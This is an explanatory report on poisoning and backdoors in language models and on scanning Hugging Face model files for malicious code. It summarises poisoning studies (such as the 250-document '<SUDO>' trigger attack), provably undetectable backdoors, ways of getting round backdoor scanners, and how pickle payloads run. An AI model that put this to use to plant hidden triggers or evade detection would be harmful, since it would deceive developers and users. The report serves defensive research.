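Even 0.01% of a large model's training data is a lot of text, so poisoning thresholds given as percentages can make large models look safe. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the percentage matters (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model was normally trained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest were trained on over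 20 times as much text as the smallest.

The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then the trigger, `<SUDO>`, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

They tested each model on 300 texts, with and without the trigger, and measured perplexity, which rises as the generated text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant visibly degraded text.

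The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the results with 250 documents varied by model size. In Anthropic's published graphs, the smallest model finished at an increase of about 240, while the two largest reached between 400 and 500. With 500 documents, all four sizes finished close together.

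Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the researchers trained a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

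The study has important limits. The models trained from scratch learned only to produce gibberish, a nuisance that is easy to notice. The more dangerous behaviour came from fine-tuning, where an attacker needs access to a much smaller and more closely guarded dataset. The researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor in Pythia. The researchers also placed the poisoned documents in the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a company's filters. Anthropic considers getting documents into the training data a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents needed.

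*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether text planted in public online discussions could make models favour one named thing over another. After instruction tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. The effect was a general bias with no trigger, so a backdoor with a trigger might survive tuning better.

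*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text depends on its size and on how far training has progressed. The figure of 250 is therefore best read as a result for one simple attack on models of up to 13 billion parameters. It still shows that poisoned text can be harmful even when it makes up a tiny percentage of the training data.

### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly find

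Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm secretly sells customers a way to get approved by changing the last few digits of the amount they request.

One version uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The firm changes the model so that it reverses its decision whenever the least significant digits of an application form a valid signature. The bank can't forge a signature, so it can't find even one application on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. This works for any classifier, but the proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the bank can only submit applications and see the answers.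 It therefore doesn't cover models downloaded from a hub, whose inner workings anyone can inspect.

In the other version, the firm runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that start the process. A bank with the weights, the data and those random numbers still can't tell in any feasible amount of time whether the model has a backdoor.

This stronger proof covers two simple kinds of model, an older method called Random Fourier Features and networks with a single hidden layer. Each case assumes that a mathematical problem is hard, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The paper doesn't extend the proof to the deep networks used for language.

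Further training may not remove these backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature backdoor can survive it, but did not settle whether the other version can.

Poisoned data is a weaker tool. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that an attacker who works only through labelled examples has to teach the model to recognise the trigger. Suppose this takes 500 examples. A defender with 500 similar examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger about as well. If the attacker's model misses 2% of triggers and reacts wrongly to 1% of other inputs, the defender can expect the same error rates. The attacker can't get around this with a trigger rule too complicated for the defender to learn, because the attacker's model couldn't learn it from the poisoned data either.

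Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. The attack and the reconstruction both worked when the secret rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger. These usually come from an incident or a lucky test, so the result helps after somebody has found the problem. The result also doesn't apply to an attacker who sets the weights directly, which anyone who uploads a model to a hub can do.

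### What scanners found in 2026

Most real attackers will probably use ordinary fine-tuning, which leaves traces. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents Microsoft's scanner, the best documented of 2026, which relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that created the backdoor.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has it generate text from there under 510 different settings. It collects strings that recur in the output, then tests each one by placing it before ordinary questions.

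A real trigger changes how the model works in ways the scanner can measure. The model's attention, the mechanism that weighs how much each part of the text affects the others, connects the rest of the prompt to the trigger unusually weakly. The output also becomes more predictable and less like the normal answer. The scanner ranks the strings by these signs and checks whether any of the top ten changes the model's behaviour. It doesn't need the exact trigger, since part of one often works.

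The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had made themselves. It caught 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed sentence and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Even a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a scan of a million clean models.

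The five fixed-sentence models that the scanner missed scored close to zero, so a low score doesn't mean a model is clean. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends it as one defence among several.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a different backdoor, triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random outputs was related to Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have triggered the backdoor. The test isn't a full trial of Microsoft's scanner, because it used one sampling setting and the scanner uses 510, but it suggests that backdoors with a loosely defined trigger leak much less.

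Hughes and colleagues tried a more direct search, assuming that the defender knows what bad behaviour to look for but not the trigger. For each model, they tested about 24,000 random tokens on roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced that behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

This result overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A defender would have to try the whole vocabulary, and a two-token trigger drawn from 24,000 tokens has 576 million possibilities. Three other search methods, all more sophisticated, never found a trigger.

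False hits were common too. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens made the model classify harmful messages as safe. A second measurement, of how each token affects the model's internal sensitivity, removed most of the false hits. A model that almost any random token can break is worth rejecting even if it has no backdoor.

The newest methods read the weights without running the model. In tests using two small language models, the method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But an attacker who knew the method could train a model to defeat it. In all eight models trained this way, some part of the weights still pointed to the trigger, but the rule for combining the evidence picked something else. Tanveer combines several kinds of test and concludes that the results can help investigators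 decide which models to examine but can't certify that a model is clean.

A public database could record a positive result with some confidence if the entry includes a trigger that other people can try. An entry for a negative result should list the scanner, its version, and the kinds of backdoor it can find, because the result means little without those details.

### Recording a tainted dataset

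A record for a poisoned dataset needs details that an ordinary software record doesn't have. If the dataset is a list of image URLs, its name and version aren't enough, because two people can download the same version and get different images. The record should also list the affected domains and the dates when the attacker controlled them, so that people who downloaded the images earlier know their copies are unaffected. If the dataset is a saved copy of a site such as Wikipedia, the record should give the date of the copy. The live article can be misleading, because a volunteer may have already removed the poisoned text.

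Hashes of the bad items would let anyone search an old copy of the dataset for them. The record should give both the number and the percentage of poisoned examples, because the number, not the percentage, mattered in the 250-document study. It should also indicate whether somebody has shown that the data corrupts a model or has only found suspicious items in it.

Smaller datasets taken from the affected one also need to be on the list. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely download the largest image datasets whole and more often use subsets such as LAION-Aesthetics, which comes almost entirely from a LAION dataset with more than two billion images. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) already has entries on datasets, so this information could go there.

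The list of models trained on a poisoned dataset would be the hardest part of its database entry to fill in. Many developers don't publish what data they used, and people who fine-tune a model may not name the original. But most users need this list, because they have the model and have never seen the dataset.

Withdrawing a dataset protects people who haven't downloaded it yet. But a model doesn't access its training data when it runs, so the effect of the bad examples stays in the weights of every model already trained on them.

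The only sure way to remove a backdoor that came from training data is to retrain the model without that data, which few users can afford. Cheaper repairs are unreliable. Safety training failed to remove backdoors in an earlier Anthropic experiment that Microsoft cites. Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of their models. Removing half of a model's attention components cut one kind of backdoor's success rate from about 21% to 10%, but also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Removing 90% made another backdoor, which caused models to write negatively, more effective, even though the models' scores on the knowledge test fell to chance level.

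Deleting every copy of a poisoned dataset can make things worse, because a defender needs the planted examples to reconstruct the trigger by Kaneko's method. Publishing the examples openly is also dangerous, because anyone could then use the trigger against models that are still running. A sensible compromise would be to take the dataset down, publish the hashes, and keep the poisoned examples for researchers and for developers who need to test their models.

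## How model files are scanned and the findings published

The scanners that check uploads to Hugging Face every day look for code that a model file would run when someone loads it. Most are static scanners, which read a file without running it. Scanners that look for backdoored weights, which are harder to find, are still mostly research tools.

### How a static scanner reads a file

This pickle file is 29 bytes long and harmless. Loading it makes Python print the word "hello".

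```
cbuiltins
print
(S'hello'
tR.
```

A real PyTorch model is usually a ZIP archive with the pickle inside, so a scanner unpacks the archive first. It then translates the pickle's compact codes into readable instructions. Python comes with a tool for this, pickletools, which lists six instructions for the file above:

| Instruction | What it does |
|---|---|
| GLOBAL 'builtins print' | Imports the function `print` |
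| MARK | Starts a group of inputs |
| STRING 'hello' | Adds the text "hello" |
| TUPLE | Closes the group |
| REDUCE | Calls the function with those inputs |
| STOP | Ends the file |

Most instructions in a real model file only rebuild lists, numbers and text, so the scanner can ignore them. It keeps the ones that import or call something. Here it finds one import, `builtins.print`, and one call.

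Next, the scanner looks up the function's name in a list. A forbidden list contains functions that can do damage, such as `os.system`, which runs operating-system commands. An allowed list contains functions that ordinary models need. `print` is usually on neither list, because it is harmless and no model needs it to load, so a scanner using a forbidden list would pass it and one using an allowed list would flag it.

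Finally, the scanner assigns a severity. Hugging Face labels a pickle file "safe", "caution" or "unsafe". *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) reports that in 2024 names such as `exec` and `eval`, which run any Python code they receive, got a red flag, while less worrying names got a yellow, orange or grey one. A scanner with lists of both safe and dangerous names would probably give `print` a middle rating, since it is on neither list.

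If an attacker replaced `print` with `os.system` and "hello" with a command, the file would still have the same six instructions. Only the names would change, so these scanners depend heavily on their lists.

### What lists of names get wrong

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, mainly uses a blocklist. Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs, uses both.

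Fickling flagged 99.5% of the harmless models it could scan. By default it allows only a few basic Python names, such as `set` and `bool`, while models routinely need functions from machine-learning libraries. Its warnings therefore do little to help users tell harmful models from harmless ones. PickleScan flagged 28.7% of harmless models. ModelScan flagged only 4.9%, but its error rates exclude the roughly one-fifth of the test set that it failed to scan.

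Some functions have both legitimate and malicious uses. For example, `getattr` fetches part of an object by name, and an attacker can use it to get a dangerous function. Ultralytics YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, uses it while loading to fetch the function that runs the detection layer. A scanner that checks only for the name `getattr` must either flag the YOLO models or miss the attack.

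### Following the data

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) presents MalHug, a scanner that examines what suspicious code does. When MalHug finds a risky instruction in a pickle file, it converts the file into a form close to ordinary Python and extracts any code stored in a function's inputs. It then traces how data moves through that code.

MalHug checks model files for data being sent where it shouldn't go. It has a set of pairs, each with a source of data and a suspicious destination, such as a computer's settings and a website. Many legitimate programs read settings or contact websites, but a model file that sends the settings to a website is probably stealing them. MalHug also searches for text patterns, such as known malicious shell commands, that data-flow analysis alone can't detect.

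MalHug ran for more than three months in 2024 on a copy of Hugging Face belonging to Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It identified 91 malicious models among 705,991, and nine malicious loading scripts among 176,386 datasets. Some of these were experiments by researchers. The models used `getattr` 3,775 times, and Zhao and colleagues found none of those uses to be malicious.

The MalHug paper does not measure how many malicious models the tool missed, because no good collection of known examples existed to test it on. It compares MalHug with other scanners on features, such as which formats each tool reads, but gives no error rates.

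### Running the file

Scanners can also load a model in isolation and monitor what it does. Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 models in Docker containers, which keep a program apart from the rest of the computer. Their tracer recorded signs of trouble such as new programs starting, network connections and changes to file permissions.

The scan flagged 86 files, and the researchers checked each one by hand and found that 14 were malicious. The other 72 only opened a connection point on the local machine and then closed it. Nine of the malicious files gave an outsider control of the victim's command line. The other five opened a web browser, listed files or printed a taunt, and appear to have been made by people trying out the technique.

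Tracing shows what the code did, with less guesswork, but it requires running a file that may be hostile. Qin and colleagues excluded the tracer from their comparison for that reason.

### A loading policy for each library

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that tries to prevent harm while a model is being loaded, so that nobody has to decide in advance whether the file is malicious. The tool analyzes the source code of the library used to make the model, works out which types of object that library's models contain and which functions rebuild them, and produces a list of allowed types and functions for that library alone.

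When the user loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's normal pickle loader. If the file refers to a function that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes an empty stand-in and stops the program only if something tries to use it. This lets it load models that contain unneeded details left over from training. Producing a list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and loading was about 2% slower.

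PyTorch's `weights_only` setting also uses an allowlist, but it uses the same one for every library. This works well for many models, but in tests by Kellas and colleagues it loaded none of the 18 models from flair, a text-processing library, while PickleBall loaded 17. PickleBall loaded only 15 of 51 models from YOLO version 11, partly because the YOLO models refer to the same code by inconsistent names.

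Qin and colleagues built their own scanner, DITTO, which steps through the pickle without carrying out the risky instructions. It keeps only the steps connected to unfamiliar functions, which were two of 258 in one malicious model. A language model then makes the final classification, based on whether those steps look like ordinary loading. DITTO takes about four seconds per model, compared with a fraction of a second for the older scanners.

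DITTO's results depend heavily on which language model it uses. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it missed none of the 92 malicious models, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24. In seven of DITTO's 20 false alarms over three runs with DeepSeek, the language model described harmless behaviour but still gave the verdict "likely malicious". The language model also has to read text that an attacker may have written to mislead it, and the researchers did only preliminary tests of such attacks.

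### Measured accuracy

| Approach | Tool | Harmless models flagged or refused | Malicious models missed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden list | ModelScan | 6.3% | 10.7% | Kellas and colleagues |
| Forbidden list | ModelScan | 4.9% | 8.4% | Qin and colleagues |
| Allowed list | Fickling | 99.5% | 1.2% | Qin and colleagues |
| Both lists | PickleScan | 28.7% | 0% | Qin and colleagues |
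| One allowed list, enforced during loading | PyTorch `weights_only` | 37.7% | 0% | Kellas and colleagues |
| An allowed list for each library | PickleBall | 20.2% | 0% | Kellas and colleagues |
| Running the file in isolation | The 2024 tracer | 0% | 47.6% | Kellas and colleagues |
| A language model judging the steps | DITTO | 0.7% | 0% | Qin and colleagues |
| Data-flow analysis | MalHug | Not measured | Not measured | – |

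Studies have thus found malicious payloads that scanners miss, at rates from zero to nearly half depending on the tool and the test.

The false-alarm rates depend heavily on which harmless models the researchers chose. All 95 models that `weights_only` refused came from four libraries, and 63 of them came from YOLO. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that `weights_only` would have refused a model in 15.4% of them, less than half the rate in the table.

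Each team also tested its tool on a collection it had assembled, and both tools performed well. Qin and colleagues reused most of the earlier collection in theirs, but removed one model from its malicious set after running it in isolation and finding no malicious behavior.

A scanner with a 0% miss rate on the 92 malicious models may still miss other attacks. A scanner that misses 3% of attacks would catch all 92 about 6% of the time, and a new kind of attack might not resemble any of them.

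### What Hugging Face shows

A model's Hugging Face page shows results from several scanners. Digregorio and colleagues list ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program; Hugging Face's own pickle scan; a search for passwords and keys that uploaders left in by accident; and services from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. According to KIberblick, the malware scan covers only files under 2 GB. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 3.5 GB even at 4 bits per weight, so the scan skips many of the files people most want to download.

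The pickle scan is also becoming less relevant to new models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 45% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two teams identified pickle files differently, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. People still download the older models, though.

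Qin and colleagues also collected Hugging Face's labels for 8,859 of these newer pickle files:

| Label | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 65.9% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 33.8% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |

An inspection of all 21 "unsafe" files found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr`. The label may still be correct for other files, because the sample contains only popular repositories, and much malware sits in new ones that few people have found. But a user who sees "caution" on a third of all pickle files will probably start to ignore it.

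Another 685 pickle files in the sample had no Hugging Face scan result. One, from IBM, was in a repository with 2.6 million monthly downloads. A file without a warning may therefore not have been checked.

#### How often scanners disagree

In early 2024, Protect AI scanned more than 400,000 models with ModelScan. According to its article *Taking Security at Face Value*, which also promoted the company's paid product, Guardian, 3,354 of the models used functions that could run arbitrary code, and Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of those (40%) as unsafe. The main reason was that Hugging Face's scanner read only pickle files, while ModelScan also read Keras and TensorFlow models. But Protect AI also found a few files that called functions such as `exec`, which Hugging Face's rules should have caught.

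Casey and colleagues reported a wider gap. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged only 38% of 13,466 files in formats they considered unsafe. But just over half of the unflagged files were in two formats, NumPy and ONNX, that Zhao and colleagues class as not vulnerable to code injection. Casey and colleagues' ONNX attack requires the victim to extract a piece of text from the file and run it, so leaving such files unflagged isn't obviously a mistake.

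Qin and colleagues ran three scanners on the 685 pickle files that Hugging Face hadn't labelled, all of which were harmless. Fickling flagged 99.4% of those it could scan, and PickleScan flagged 22.8%. ModelScan flagged none, but it could scan only 69.5% of the files.

None of these figures measures how often the labels on a model's page disagree today. Both 2024 comparisons were made before Hugging Face added Protect AI's results, and Qin and colleagues ran the tools on their own computer.

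People who never open the page may not see the labels. In early 2024, Protect AI found that a program could download and load a flagged model without showing any warning.

### Insights DB

Protect AI began working with Hugging Face in October 2024. Its commercial scanner, Guardian, checks the files in Hugging Face's public repositories. Hugging Face shows the result on the model's page, and Protect AI publishes the full report in its public database, Insights DB.

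Nguyen and colleagues describe three classes of threat in the database:

- Deserialization threats run code while the model is loading.
- Backdoor threats are architectural backdoors.
- Runtime threats run code, or use unsafe operations, when someone uses the model.

The backdoor class is narrower than its name, because it leaves out backdoors trained into the weights.

Each type of finding has a code. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* announced four new ones in 2025, including:

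| Code | Finding |
|---|---|
| PAIT-JOBLIB-101 | Suspicious code runs when a Joblib file loads (Joblib is a variant of pickle) |
| PAIT-TF-200 | A TensorFlow model contains an architectural backdoor |
| PAIT-LMAFL-300 | A llamafile, which combines a model with the program that runs it, can run malicious code during use |

The letters in the middle stand for the file format. In these examples, the first digit matches the class of threat: 1 for loading, 2 for backdoors and 3 for use. If the pattern holds, PYTCH-100 refers to a loading problem in a PyTorch file.

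One of these codes can apply to thousands of unrelated models, like a weakness type in the CWE catalogue and unlike a CVE identifier, so a report needs the model's name as well as the code.

#### What a record means

Guardian treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the code does. Protect AI argues that attackers can disguise a payload as something harmless, so inspecting the payload isn't enough. On this view, the 21 YOLO-type files that Qin and colleagues counted as false alarms could be correct findings, because any file that can call `getattr` is suspect, even if it is harmless.

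Some evidence supports the strict approach. Guardian flagged models affected by CVE-2025-1550, one of the flaws in Keras's safe mode, before the flaw became public. Guardian's developer, Protect AI, already knew about the flaw because it had been reported through huntr, the company's bug bounty programme. Huntr has more than 17,000 researchers and received over 200 reports of model file vulnerabilities in about six months.

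A record in Insights DB is weak evidence of wrongdoing. The sentiment classifier with 655,000 downloads is in the database because its file is a pickle, and it is in the same class as files that steal passwords. Someone choosing a model can't tell from the class alone whether a file is malicious.

#### Size and present state

By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. It had found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Hugging Face was requesting results 226 million times a month.

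There is little more recent information. Nguyen and colleagues extracted 16,977 flagged model names in January 2026, so the database was available then, but they still used the April 2025 totals for its size. *Reporting New Threats*, an undated documentation page from Palo Alto Networks, which now owns Protect AI, still directs customers to Insights DB for the company's latest discoveries. This suggests the database is still online, but doesn't show how much of the hub it covers. Hugging Face now has more than twice as many public model repositories as Protect AI had scanned by April 2025.

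### Why the published counts differ

Anyone looking for the number of bad models on Hugging Face will find several very different answers:

| Source | Date | What they counted | Number found | Number examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Early 2024 | Models that can run arbitrary code | 3,354 | Over 400,000 |
| Casey and colleagues | 2024 | Malicious files | 14 | 12,973 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mid-2024 | Malicious models | 91 | 705,991 |
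| Protect AI | April 2025 | Models with an unsafe or suspicious issue | 51,700 | 1.41 million repositories |
| Nguyen and colleagues | January 2026 | Model names flagged in Insights DB | 16,977 | – |
| Düzgün | November 2026 | Models with certain kinds of malware | 5 | 3.27 million repositories |

Protect AI's 2025 figure for Hugging Face is 3.7% of repositories. Düzgün's figure, from 19 months later, is 0.00015%, about 24,000 times lower. Protect AI counted models that could be dangerous, while Düzgün counted only models that contained one of a few kinds of malware, so the difference doesn't show how much safer Hugging Face became.

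Scan totals also depend on whether they count repositories, versions or issues. Protect AI had scanned about three versions per repository, and the average flagged model had nearly seven issues. The company had examined four million *versions*, but in May 2026, a year after that count, The Next Web (2026) reported that it had examined "more than four million models".

It is unclear why the number of flagged models fell from 51,700 in Protect AI's total to 16,977 in the later extract. The extract may leave out "suspicious" results, which Protect AI's total includes. Owners may also have deleted some models, or Protect AI may have changed its rules. Until somebody compares the two lists, the fall shouldn't count as evidence that the hub has become safer.

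### When almost every alarm is false

In the 2024 tracing study, 72 of the 86 alarms were false, even though the tracer wrongly flagged only about 0.6% of the harmless models it ran. It ran so many more harmless models than malicious ones that the false alarms far outnumbered all the malicious models.

The problem gets worse on a whole hub. The scan of November 2026 covered 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, and found five malicious models. Suppose a scanner catches all five but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The calculation is:

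- harmless repositories: 226,310 − 5 = 226,305
- false alarms: 1% of 226,305 = about 2,263
- real alarms: 5
- share of alarms that are real: 5 ÷ 2,268 = 0.22%, or about one in 454

If an analyst needed ten minutes to check each alarm, the whole pile would take more than nine working weeks. A better scanner helps, but it has to be far better:

| Harmless repositories wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
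|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22,631 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 2,263 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 226 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 23 | 18% |

For half its alarms to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one in 45,000 harmless repositories. No tool in the accuracy table comes close to that rate, and a test on 959 harmless models is too small to show that a tool has achieved it.

Test collections hide the problem of false alarms because they contain so much malware. In the collection that Qin and colleagues used, about one model in 11 was malicious, and 93% of DITTO's alarms were correct. MalHug found roughly one malicious model in 7,800 on Hugging Face. At that rate, DITTO would catch about 130 malicious models in every million scanned and raise around 7,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 50 would be correct.

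The count of five malicious GGUF models is probably too low. ThreatRoundup reports that the scan parsed 572,184 chat templates and looked for poisoned templates and data hidden in GGUF files. It was not designed to find backdoors in the weights. It also missed anything Hugging Face had already taken down, such as the 13 repositories from the ARTEX campaign, which were disabled two days earlier. Düzgün makes gguf-radar, the scanning tool the article recommends, so he has an interest in people taking the threat seriously. Even if there were 100 malicious models instead of five, about 96% of the alarms from a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would still be false.

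A hub could show fewer false warnings by requiring two scanners to agree, but this helps less when the scanners have similar lists and so make similar mistakes. If each scanner wrongly flagged 1% of harmless repositories and their mistakes were unrelated, only about 23 of the 226,305 would get a false warning. But when Qin and colleagues gave the 21 harmless files marked "unsafe" to ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling, all three flagged every one.

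## The AI Risk Database and its scores for public models

Robust Intelligence, a company that sold software for testing AI models, opened the AI Risk Database in March 2023, about a year and a half before Protect AI began working with Hugging Face. The database was free and community-supported, and it used some of the same tests as the company's software. Its aim was broader than that of Insights DB, which covers what a scanner finds in a model's files. Robust Intelligence also wanted to cover how a model behaves and to let outside researchers add their own findings.

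The AI Risk Database launched with over 170,000 models from Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub, according to Robust Intelligence's *Introducing the AI Risk Database* (2023). By August 2023, it had more than 260,000, according to Robust Intelligence (2023). Datasets did not have their own entries.

### What an entry held

A user could look up a model by its name, by its repository's address, or by its package URL, a standard text string that can also name the exact version. The entry had four parts:

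- scores from tests of the model's behaviour;
- reports of specific problems, from people or automated tools;
- a bill of materials, which listed the files in each version of the model;
- the results of scanning those files for risky code.

The scanner closely examined pickle, PyTorch, NumPy, TensorFlow and YAML files (YAML is a text format often used for settings). Users could also search the whole database for a piece of code, such as `os.system`, to see which models contained it.

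The bill of materials also showed when the same file appeared in several repositories. This could have helped to find renamed copies, because a duplicated repository contains an identical weights file. A search for that file would not find fine-tuned or compressed versions, because their weights are different.

### Reports and votes

Anyone aged 18 or over with a GitHub account could file a report. Each report included a description, links as evidence and, ideally, steps to reproduce the problem. Robust Intelligence started the collection with automatic reports from its own platform and invited others to contribute theirs.

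Other users could then vote on a report's quality and accuracy. With enough votes, well-supported reports would rank above mistaken ones without the company having to check each one. Robust Intelligence's *Terms of Service* (2023) banned false reports and allowed the company to edit or remove any report, but did not require it to screen them first. The terms also listed user reports among the factors behind a model's "Risk Overview", so a false report could have made a good model look risky until someone noticed.

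Under the terms, people were supposed to submit only what they were willing to make public. The database therefore seems to have had no private stage like the four days in which React's developers prepared a fix before announcing their flaw. The lack of a private stage matters more for a mistake the owner could repair than for a malicious model, where a quick warning is best.

Voting also relies on people to check reports, which may require downloading and running the model. Few people have a reason to do this for an obscure model, so a report with no votes might be wrong, or correct but unread.

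### The tests

The scores covered three kinds of risk:

| Risk | What the tests measured | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Whether an attacker can find inputs that make the model fail | Tiny changes to an image; look-alike letters or synonyms in a text |
| Fairness | Whether the model works well for different groups of people | Inputs that represent different demographic groups |
| Operational | Whether the model copes with new data and small everyday changes | A flipped image, altered contrast, common misspellings |

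The security tests included attacks that need only query access. Like a customer of an online service, the attacker can send inputs and see the answers but can't see the weights. Two of the attacks came from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source collection of attacks and defences. Square Attack recolours a randomly placed square in a picture, sends the picture to the model, and keeps the change if the model becomes less confident in the right answer. It repeats this until the model misclassifies the picture or the attacker runs out of queries.

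HopSkipJump needs only the label a model outputs, not its confidence score. It starts with a picture that the model already labels wrongly and changes it step by step to be closer to the original, while keeping the label wrong. By the end, a person can barely tell the two pictures apart.

In text, an attacker can replace a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. A reader sees no difference, but the tokenizer receives a different character and may split the word into unfamiliar pieces. A spam filter could then miss a word it would normally catch.

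One operational test compared a model's results on its training data with its results on a holdout set of examples kept out of training. A model that gets 99% right on the first and 80% on the second has partly memorised its training examples. The categories overlapped a little, since Robust Intelligence gave misspellings as an example of an operational test but also counted deliberately inserted typos as attacks.

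These tests were unlikely to find a backdoor, because a random square or a swapped letter would match its trigger only by chance.

#### Most models could not be tested

Robust Intelligence tested a model only if its publisher had named a dataset and the company could find that dataset. The requirement was reasonable, since measuring a bird classifier's accuracy takes labelled pictures of birds, but it must have excluded most models on the hub.

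Lazarine, Pulipaka and colleagues collected details of 373,634 Hugging Face models between February 2023 and January 2024 for *Collecting, Linking, and Assessing Machine Learning Open-Source Software*. Only 5% of the models had a training dataset listed. At that rate, about 8,600 of the first 170,000 models in the AI Risk Database would have qualified, or fewer if some of the datasets were no longer available. The number could be higher if Robust Intelligence also accepted datasets mentioned only in a model card's text.

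In its launch announcement, the company nevertheless promised "comprehensive test results and corresponding risk scores for over 170,000 models", but it didn't say how many models it had tested. Most entries probably had file information but no test scores.

The rule also excluded almost all models of some kinds. *Assessing the Vulnerabilities of the Open-Source Artificial Intelligence (AI) Landscape*, by Kathikar, Nair and colleagues, covers a smaller collection of about 110,000 models. Of these, 11,009 were reinforcement learning models, which learn by trial and error, for instance by playing a game, and none had a dataset listed.

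### Grading on a curve

Robust Intelligence compared each model's pass rate with those of the other models it had tested, which it called "grading on a curve", and reported the results as percentiles. On the simplest such scale, a model at the 60th percentile has a higher pass rate than 60% of the others.

A model's percentile can therefore change when the model doesn't. Suppose the company has tested model A and 200 other image classifiers. A passes 62% of its tests, and 120 of the others pass a smaller share, which puts A at the 60th percentile. The company then tests 300 more models. If most of these are newer and more robust, perhaps only 30 do worse than A, and A falls to the 30th percentile. If most are weak, perhaps 270 do worse, and A rises to the 78th.

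| Other models tested | Models with a lower pass rate than A | A's pass rate | A's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 200 | 120 | 62% | 60th |
| The first 200 plus 300 sturdy models | 120 + 30 = 150 of 500 | 62% | 30th |
| The first 200 plus 300 weak models | 120 + 270 = 390 of 500 | 62% | 78th |

A company that refused any model below the 50th percentile would accept A at first but reject it after the sturdy models arrived, even though A's weights had not changed.

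Many of the added models may be derived from one popular model and share its weaknesses. If that model is weak, adding its derivatives to the comparison makes unrelated models look better.

A relative score is still useful for some decisions. A raw pass rate of 62% means little to someone who doesn't know what other models achieve. If two models do the same job and the company tested both on the same data, the one with the much higher score is probably more robust. The score also came from an outside tester, whereas the results on a model card usually come from the model's publisher, who wants people to download it.

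But a percentile doesn't show whether a model is good enough for a buyer, because the best model gets a high score even if every available model is fragile. An overall score also hides which tests a model failed, and these matter differently to different users. Failing a test with look-alike letters matters more to someone running a spam filter, whose opponents will try them, than to someone sorting their own holiday photographs.

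Some of the failures a test records are correct behavior. A horizontal flip turns the letter "b" into "d", so a model that reads letters should change its answer. A test that requires the same answer would mark the change as a mistake, and only someone who knows what the model is for would see that the model was right.

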